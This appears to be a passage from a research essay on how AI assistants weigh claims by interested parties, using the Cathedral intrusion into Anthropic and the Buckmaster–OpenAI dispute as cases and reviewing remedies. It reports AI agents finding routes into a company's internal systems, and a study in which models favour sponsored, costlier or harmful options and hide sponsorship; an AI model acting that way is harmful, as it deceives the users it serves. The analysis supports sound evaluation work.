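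English law has a related defence in section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013, which requires the publisher to have reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. If the publisher gave an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant, the court must disregard its failure to verify the accusation.

The Firm H post fits the American exception badly because an anonymous poster isn't a responsible, prominent organisation. Both versions of the defence also favour publishers who report a dispute without taking sides, so developers have a legal reason to prefer attributing claims without drawing a conclusion. The sample answer above does conclude that the leak is unproven and that the manager's self-damaging statement is probably true, but this is less risky than endorsing the accusation.

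American courts have had few chances to apply these rules to AI. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its reliability and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Walters also couldn't show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered any loss.

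Other claimants may have stronger cases. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false claims by its chatbot, and after Meta settled in August 2025, he sued Google. The *Walters* ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts, and Meta's settlement didn't decide any legal question.

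In these three disputes, the AI allegedly made up claims or got them wrong. Accurately repeating a real person's false accusation is a different problem, and a better model wouldn't necessarily avoid it. The research assistant would have to recognise that the accusation was weak, or at least not endorse it.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 the Washington Post reported that AI agents run by a security startup, Cathedral, had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). The agents exploited flaws in business software made by other companies. Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic programme that rewards researchers for reporting vulnerabilities.

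Both companies have a lot at stake. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so a break-in at a famous AI company is excellent advertising. Its four founders used to work for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and one of them, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to play down the incident. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the company joined the Nasdaq in November at a valuation of about $2 trillion.

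Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. This confirmation is the best evidence of the break-in, because Anthropic would have preferred to deny it. The word "limited" deserves less trust, because it is Anthropic's own description and nobody can check it without a list of the systems.

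Anthropic also said that Cathedral hadn't reached users' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This denial serves Anthropic's interest, but Cathedral's behaviour supports it. Reaching the weights would have been a far bigger story, and Cathedral doesn't seem to have claimed to have done so.

Several apparent contradictions disappear on a close reading. Anthropic said that the researchers spent days failing to break into its own software before turning to other companies' products. Cathedral's figure of 12 hours is compatible with that if it covers only the attempt that worked. Both facts matter, because the days of failure suggest that Anthropic's own software was hard to break into, and the 12 hours suggest that its suppliers' software wasn't.

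Anthropic's account of its response is harder to interpret. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said that the company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that Anthropic shut off access the same day. That could mean the day of the first alert or the day of Cathedral's report. If it was the day of the report, the alert may not have led anyone to act. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody else did.

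Two disagreements remain. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice. The programme's rules and Anthropic's access logs could largely settle whether Cathedral broke the rules. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, adds that Cathedral's report was still a draft and that nobody had named the software suppliers.

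The Post also asked an outsider, Alex Stamos, to review the draft. According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, and that many companies struggle to manage outside software but Anthropic could have done better. Stamos isn't entirely disinterested, because he is the security chief of Cognition, which competes with Anthropic in AI coding agents. Still, his assessment partly supports each side, which makes it more credible than either side's own.

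An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration was more alarmed, saying that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. The official's opinion deserves less weight as evidence about Anthropic's security because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic and at least three federal agencies had hired Cathedral.

Yildirim, Tangermann and 凤凰网 all relied on the Post's report, so an assistant that finds all three articles still has only one account of the incident. That account is enough to establish that the break-in happened, because neither company disputes it. A fair answer would first say that both companies agree Cathedral's agents got into some of Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. It would then say that they disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral followed the rules. "Cathedral claims it hacked Anthropic,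 which disputes the claim" would attribute both positions but mislead the reader about the most important fact, by suggesting that the companies disagree about whether there was a break-in.

### Buckmaster and OpenAI

The second dispute is about credit. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds. This solved a Millennium Prize Problem, which carries a $1 million reward. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had taken up his and Alpöge's approach after hearing about their unpublished work.

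The approach was to apply a smooth outside force to the fluid. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge used it in August to solve a version of the problem for the simpler Euler equations, which ignore viscosity. Buckmaster wrote that he knew of almost nobody else working this way, so the word "forced" in OpenAI's result was "a bright red flag". He had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says he got no answer when he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions.

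An assistant has to be careful not to overstate what Buckmaster alleged. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." He asked for an independent investigation. But Ferreira's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) has an alternative page title in which Buckmaster "says OpenAI scraped Codex session". An assistant that relied on that title would attribute to him an accusation he expressly declined to make.

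The parties have something to gain here too. Buckmaster and Alpöge want credit for work that took months, and Alpöge's employer competes with OpenAI. OpenAI was preparing to go public, as TNW points out, and proof of its models' rapid progress is worth money to it.

Both sides agree about how OpenAI's effort began. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company started on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and later realised the rumour related to Buckmaster and Alpöge. The admission is somewhat embarrassing for OpenAI, so it is easy to believe. But a rumour that somebody has solved a problem doesn't reveal how they did it. Buckmaster had heard through Alpöge that news of their progress had reached OpenAI, but this is second-hand evidence and doesn't show how much detail OpenAI received.

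OpenAI offered an innocent explanation for the shared approach. The prize problem's official description has four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to different groups of AI agents. The agents could also search a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed the strategy. OpenAI adds that its own solution for the Euler equations used no outside force, unlike the pair's.

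The shared approach is stronger evidence of a tip the less likely OpenAI's agents were to find it without one. Suppose they would have used it 95% of the time after a tip. If they would have used it half the time without one, the match is only about twice as likely with a tip as without, which is weak evidence. If Buckmaster is right that hardly anyone would choose this route, and the chance without a tip was 5%, the match is 19 times as likely with one. The published work and the wording of the prize problem make the 50% figure more plausible, but a mathematician in the field may be a better judge than an assistant.

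The question about Codex is separate, because OpenAI could have trained on the drafts without any employee reading them. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It conceded that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. This admission doesn't prove the rest of the statement, but it makes it somewhat more credible, because a company inventing a denial would probably have left it out.

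*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) calls this OpenAI's initial account, so an assistant should check whether the company has since revised it. The article adds that no evidence proves the pair's private work trained the model. OpenAI's training records might settle the question.

The two sides also disagree about a private call on 6 September. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, asked him why he would ruin his career by going public, which Buckmaster took as a threat. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck confirms that he made a remark about risking a career and apologises for an "extremely poor choice of words". He says that he withdrew the remark at once, and that Buckmaster had threatened to go to the press with unfounded accusations. An assistant can therefore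 report that Bubeck made a remark about risking a career, but not what he meant by it.

Buckmaster also wrote that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge "removed from authorship". Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work, and that they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, which he felt an Anthropic employee shouldn't author. These accounts may describe the same conversation, because the quoted words don't specify which paper Bubeck meant. Live Science says he meant the paper the pair were preparing, which makes an ambiguous complaint more serious.

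OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Bubeck had acted with integrity. His statement adds little, because he had an interest in defending the company and, by his own account, had learned about events by talking to the team. TNW lists evidence that would help more, including which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on their data, and OpenAI's agent logs.

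A fair short answer would say that OpenAI admits it began its effort after hearing rumours about the pair's work, and that it has recognised their priority on the forced Euler problem. It would add that no public evidence shows that OpenAI used their drafts or learned their method from them, and that both teams built on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. It should not call the dispute "plagiarism", which goes further than Buckmaster did, or say that OpenAI has disproved his concerns, which its evidence does not show.

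### When the assistant has a stake of its own

A user who asks Claude about Cathedral, or ChatGPT about Buckmaster, is asking a product about its own maker. Advertising creates a similar conflict of interest. If Firm H paid for advertisements in a chatbot, the chatbot's owner would lose money by upsetting the firm.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models handle a commercial conflict. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions encouraged but didn't require the assistant to favour those airlines. The assistant had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

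Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored service likely to harm the user, such as a predatory loan, 71% of the time.

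Models that put the user first in one respect didn't always do so in another. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the lower rates of recommending the expensive flight, but 98% of the time it failed to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored, compared with 89% for GPT-5.1.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about disputes. The company had told the models which airlines to favour, but a developer may not have told its model to defend it. Flight prices are also easier to compare than two accounts of a break-in. A model might still favour its developer, because the developer chose the training data and which answers to reward. Or it might overcompensate and treat its developer more harshly than the evidence supports, as GPT-4.1 did to users when Christian and Mazor told it not to be sycophantic.

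The developers have rules against this kind of bias. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to treat benefiting the company financially as a goal in itself. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to assess Anthropic's conduct as candidly as anyone else's, and to help with a critical news story about the company just as it would with one about another firm. It also asks Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own behaviour could cause Anthropic, which could conflict with the demand for candour. Claude should avoid making a false statement about Cathedral, which would cause harm of that kind. An accurate statement that Anthropic managed its software suppliers badly might also hurt the company's reputation, but leaving it out for that reason would be the bias that the constitution forbids.

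An assistant in this position should tell the user that its developer is a party to the dispute, but given what Cain and colleagues found about disclosure, it should do more than that. It can quote the critic's main claim, link to both sides' original statements, and rely where possible on records and on outsiders such as Stamos. It should also apply the same standard to both denials. If it describes Cathedral's assurance about minimal data access as unverified, it has to describe Anthropic's assurance about its model weights the same way, while explaining why the second is more credible.

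Asking a different company's assistant helps less than it might seem to. Claude also has a conflict of interest in the Buckmaster dispute, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and employs Alpöge, and Google competes with both companies. Agreement between ChatGPT and Claude on a fact that is awkward for one of their developers is mildly reassuring, but both may be drawing on the same article. Claude's criticism of Anthropic is not a statement against interest in the legal sense, because a model risks nothing by making it. The user still has to look at the evidence Claude cites.

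## What makes assistants weigh interest better, and how should it be tested?

A model can recognise that a speaker has a stake in the matter and still take the statement at face value, so adding the seven-step procedure to its instructions may not be enough. Researchers have tested several other remedies, which change the prompt, the documents the model reads, or the model itself. With each remedy, it is hard to tell whether the model becomes more discerning or only more suspicious.

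### Reminders, warnings and a running score

Wu and colleagues tried the simplest remedy in their experiment on YouTube adverts. They added a sentence asking the language model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The average correlation between the language models' answers and the rational model's rose from about 0.06 to 0.18. It rose in all 12 combinations of language model and prompt, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. Prompts about bias or the norms of cooperative conversation helped less.

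A correlation of 0.18 is still very weak, and a reminder can't reveal a hidden interest. If the competitor posed as a former engineer of Firm H, a model that considered the engineer's incentives would consider the wrong ones.

Robinson and colleagues tested a warning that advice "can either be helpful or manipulative", and compared it with a tool that keeps a running score of how far to trust an adviser. At each step, the tool sends the model three questions in separate conversations:

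- Which action does the adviser want?
- How good is that action, from −1 to 1?
- What would the model do without advice?

The model doesn't see the adviser's message when it answers the last two questions, so a persuasive message can't sway it. The tool converts the rating *v* into a probability of (1 + *v*)/2 that a helpful adviser would give this advice, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate whether the adviser is helpful. It then moves its trust part of the way towards that estimate:

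new trust = old trust + 0.5 × |*v*| × (Bayesian estimate − old trust)

The tool's trust in the adviser starts at 0.5. If the adviser and the model disagree, the tool follows the adviser only when that trust exceeds the model's usual success rate at the task.

If that success rate is 0.7 and the model rates the adviser's first suggestion at 0.8, the Bayesian estimate is 0.9. Trust then rises to 0.66, which is still too low for the tool to use the good advice. The first suggestion would need a rating above about 0.89 to be used. The shopping and code tasks had only one step, and helpful suggestions received an average rating of 0.54 across all the tasks.

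The results fit this calculation. The table shows how many tasks the models solved with advice, compared with about 71% without it.

| Safeguard | Hostile advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Trust-updating tool | 67% | 74% |

The tool nearly removed the adviser's influence, whether helpful or hostile. Robinson and colleagues describe it as retaining the benefit of helpful advice, but it kept only about 3 of the 20 percentage points that such advice had added. The tool may still be worth using for an agent that is usually right on its own, since hostile advice harms such an agent more than helpful advice improves it. The drawback is that each decision takes three model calls.

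A research assistant can't ignore other people so easily, because it has no knowledge of its own about Firm H's servers. The tool also relies on the model being able to judge the advice. A model can inspect a proposed code change, but it could judge an engineer's accusation only by how plausible it sounded, so the tool would trust an honest engineer less for reporting something surprising.

### Hiding which party is the user

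Christian and Mazor removed biasing information instead of asking the model to disregard it. They replaced "my side" and "their side" in the dispute with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", showed this version to a fresh copy of the model, and gave the copy's verdict to the original model.

This reduced sycophancy more than instructions did, but some remained because the models sometimes overruled the copy. Qwen accepted 94% of verdicts that favoured the user and 89% of those that didn't. A developer could prevent the overruling by passing the copy's verdict straight to the user.

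Asking a model to imagine that it doesn't know something can increase that information's effect on its answers. In a related experiment on decisions such as loans and promotions, Christian and Mazor compared GPT-4.1's answers when the text included a person's race and gender with its answers when the text left them out. The average difference was 3.85 on a log-odds scale, and it rose to 9.24 when the model was told to answer as if it didn't know these details. Showing it a rewritten version without them also increased the difference, to 7.25, because the original was still in the conversation. Models, like jurors, seem to be influenced by what they have already read even when told to disregard it, which supports keeping irrelevant and biasing material out of their context.

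The extra call takes time and money, and the models rarely made it unprompted in these disputes. When they did, they often left out facts that the copy needed. Blinding must hide only the user's identity, because a copy that didn't know the spokesperson worked for Firm H couldn't weigh the denial properly. Blinding also can't supply the other party's account when the user has told only one side.

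### Training against repetition, or removing the copies

*Whose Facts Win?* found that telling models that repetition "should not influence your choice" reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore their original preference for government sources. The researchers therefore trained a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to ignore repetition. They showed the original model two conflicting tables and showed the copy the same tables with one repeated. Training penalised the copy when its answer differed from the original's. A smaller penalty kept the copy's answers close to the original's when nothing was repeated.

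This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, in a test that set government tables against tables with no source. The main drawback was that the model's preference for the government tables also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training used newspapers and named individuals as sources, but it also worked for government agencies and social media users.

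Using this method requires changing the model's weights, and the researchers tested it on exact copies of tables, not on reworded news. It is designed to preserve the model's existing preferences, even if they are wrong. A model that favored regulators too much would still do so when a regulator had its own failure to hide. The trained model also responded less to identical tables from two different users, so it might undercount two real witnesses who happened to use the same words.

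Metales and colleagues changed the model's input without changing the model itself. Their software groups articles that appear to be copies and gives the model only the earliest one in each group. For Firm H, this would ideally keep the forum post and remove the three pages that repeat it, which would also make it clear who first made the accusation.

Comparing sequences of words linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but it can't catch rewrites by a language model. Metales and colleagues therefore added a novelty check, which looks for names, dates, numbers and quotations that the earlier article didn't contain:

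novelty = new items in the later article / all items in the later article

The software treats the later article as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. To test the full system, the researchers inserted true and false claims into real news articles. The table shows how often phi4 accepted the false ones.

| How the false claim spread | All reports shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
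| Rewrites by a language model | 67% | 14% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two colluding sources | 62% | 61% |

The result for reprints looks somewhat better than it should, because the researchers had used the same word comparison to find those reprints. phi4's acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 rejected false claims about as well, but its acceptance of true ones fell by 10 points, because repetition had also been making it more likely to accept true claims.

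The method fails when two sources collude, because they agree on a lie without copying each other. If the competitor paid two people to write separate accusations against Firm H, the software would have no copy to remove.

The novelty check also performs poorly on real articles, linking only 11 of 63 pairs that drew on the same source, probably because reporters add names and figures of their own. The news sites that repeated the forum post may well have added the chief executive's name and the firm's size, which would make their articles look independent. Because the check doesn't compare what articles assert, it might also discard a report of Firm H's denial as a copy of the accusation if both contain the same names and dates.

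### Background checks on sources

A model can judge a publisher's interest better if it knows who owns and funds the publisher. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, proposed giving models a short report on each source that covers its ownership, funding, biases and failed fact-checks. A language model drafts the report and revises it using web searches.

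Schlichtkrull had GPT-4 answer questions about controversial subjects and known misinformation, with and without such a report. Each answer was based on a single document. Eleven researchers compared the answers and preferred the one written with a report in 165 of 220 comparisons and the other in 26. They also rated the answers with reports as less misleading, at 1.57 against 2.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings measure readers' impressions, and a warning about the source may make an answer seem more trustworthy without making it more accurate.

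The gains in accuracy look smaller. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 611 yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagreed. Placing background information beside each passage raised the accuracy of three models by 1 to 2 percentage points when they answered directly. The right answer was "no" for 80% of the questions, so always answering "no" would have scored about as well as the best of the three. A measure that gives both answers equal weight also rose by about 2 points for Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which suggests a small but real benefit.

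Using credibility scores to rank the passages lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. Ge and colleagues explain that the most credible sources don't always have the most relevant evidence, and that a model may need to see a misleading claim in order to reject it. For the same reason, an assistant should label the competitor's blog instead of ranking it so low that the model never reads it.

Models also struggle to write the reports. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) collected 21,921 web documents about 200 news outlets to help them, but none of the eight models tested recovered even 30% of the facts in human-written reports. The scoring may be slightly too harsh, since in Schlichtkrull's similar test a human-written report scored only 84% when compared with itself.

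A background check on a newspaper doesn't reveal what a former engineer quoted in it has to gain, and nobody can write one about an unknown forum user. Background checks also miss any interest that isn't disclosed in a public document. Schlichtkrull acknowledges the deeper problem that a background check depends on other sources, which may need checks too. The process has to stop at sources the user already trusts.

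### The cost to honest speakers

Making a model more suspicious often makes it reject honest statements. The models lost most of the benefit of helpful advice when given either the trust-updating tool or the warning, and the note about a common origin made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims too. Giving the model specific things to look for may do less harm, as Pradhan and Goley found when they gave Claude Opus 4.5 a statistical checklist.

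Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, measured this trade-off with small models. They gave a model evidence for one of two answers and stated how reliable the evidence was, so they could calculate the correct probability. A user then disagreed. In some versions the disagreement was real evidence because the user was reliable, and in others it was only pressure. A model trained only to resist pressure also resisted new forms of it, but how often it changed its answer in response to good evidence fell to about 1%.

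Even before this training, who disagreed had little effect on how often the models changed their answers. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 60% of the time when an expert disagreed and 54% of the time when the user's answers were no better than chance. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, both figures were 92%.

Yang and Yeung's remedy resembles Christian and Mazor's blinded copy, but it works inside the model. The model first processes a version of the question without the pressure, and software records the internal activity that determines its answer. The software then imposes that activity when the model processes the original question. In their test, the model resisted pressure and responded to evidence every time. However, the method requires someone to write the version without pressure. A simpler method without this requirement responded to evidence 97% of the time but resisted pressure only 73%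 of the time.

This remedy is hard to apply to statements by interested parties, because the same sentence contains both the evidence and the reason to doubt it. For example, nobody could rewrite the security manager's remark about the chief executive to keep the information but remove the manager's wish to shift the blame.

### A direct test

A direct test would keep the facts of a case fixed, change one feature of a statement, and compare the change in the model's odds with the change that known frequencies justify. No published study seems to have done this for a speaker's stake. Wu and colleagues varied the stake but reported correlations, not the size of the discount. Yang and Yeung varied the speaker's reliability instead, though they could calculate the correct probabilities. Pradhan and Goley varied a source's claim from a bare figure to a detailed method.

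*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* offers another useful part of the design, a way to compare how much a model discounts a report with how much it should. The model had to judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from, using its own chip and a reporter's account of another. The researchers knew how often the reporter was right but didn't tell the model, so they could calculate both amounts for each report.

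To test how an assistant weighs a speaker's stake, a researcher could invent a set of firms, 20% of which have hidden a leak, and decide how often each kind of speaker makes each statement. The table uses the frequencies assumed earlier for Firm H, plus those for a former employee without a grudge, who publicly says there was no leak 10% of the time if the firm hid one and 20% of the time if it didn't. Each percentage in the table is the correct probability that the firm hid a leak, given the statement.

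| Feature that changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation or denial | Former employee accuses the firm: 71% | The same person says there was no leak: 11% |
| Speaker's stake | Accuser has no grudge: 71% | Accuser has a grudge: 43% |
| Named or anonymous | Accuser gives a real name: 64% | Accuser is anonymous: 43% |
| Bare or specific | Firm only denies it: 19% | Firm names an outside auditor: 5% |
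| One origin or several | One post repeated on four pages: 43% | Two independent anonymous posts: 69% |

The model would give a probability before reading the statement and, in a new conversation, after reading it. The researcher converts both to odds and calculates:

model's ratio = odds after the statement / odds before it

excess trust = model's ratio / justified likelihood ratio

The odds should be that the speaker's assertion is true, so for a denial they are the odds that the firm did not hide a leak. An excess trust of 1 is then correct for any statement. Above 1, the model discounts too little, and below 1, too much. Here are four possible assistants, all starting from 20%.

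| Assistant | Estimate if accuser has no grudge | Estimate if accuser has a grudge | Excess trust without grudge | Excess trust with grudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both correctly | 71% | 43% | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores grudges | 71% | 71% | 1 | 3.3 |
| Rejects anyone with a grudge | 71% | 20% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Distrusts everyone | 43% | 27% | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The assistant that distrusts everyone still believes the accuser without a grudge more than the accuser with one, so it would pass a test that checked only the direction of the change. Averaging the results can also hide errors. An assistant that moved to 60% after either accusation would have an excess trust of 0.6 for the accuser without a grudge and 2 for the accuser with one. These errors nearly cancel out, so the researcher should report the results for each kind of speaker separately.

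The hardest choice is how to give the model the frequencies. If the prompt states them, the test mostly measures arithmetic. If the prompt omits them, a wrong estimate may only reflect missing information. One solution is to include 500 short records of earlier cases from the same invented world. In these records, accusers without a grudge would have accused 30 of the 100 firms that hid a leak and 12 of the 400 that didn't. The model would have to infer that such accusers are 10 times as likely to accuse a firm that hid a leak as one that didn't. A second run with the percentages stated would distinguish poor arithmetic from a failure to consider the speaker's stake.

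The researcher should also repeat the test with full-length articles, since the models in Wu's experiment did worse with long transcripts. The accuser's grudge should appear on a different page from the accusation, and in some cases on no page at all. When it isn't disclosed, the correct estimate is an average over the people who might be speaking, so a model isn't marked down for missing undisclosed information. Finally, readers should estimate the probability from the assistant's written answer alone, because a model could give the right odds when asked and still write an answer that ignores the grudge.

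The same test could evaluate remedies. Suppose an assistant ignores grudges, and a warning lowers its estimate from 71% to 43% after every accusation. If researchers tested the warning only on accusers with a grudge, it would seem to fix the problem completely, because excess trust would fall from 3.3 to 1, the correct level. But with honest accusers who had no grudge, it would fall from 1 to 0.3, meaning the assistant would now trust them too little.
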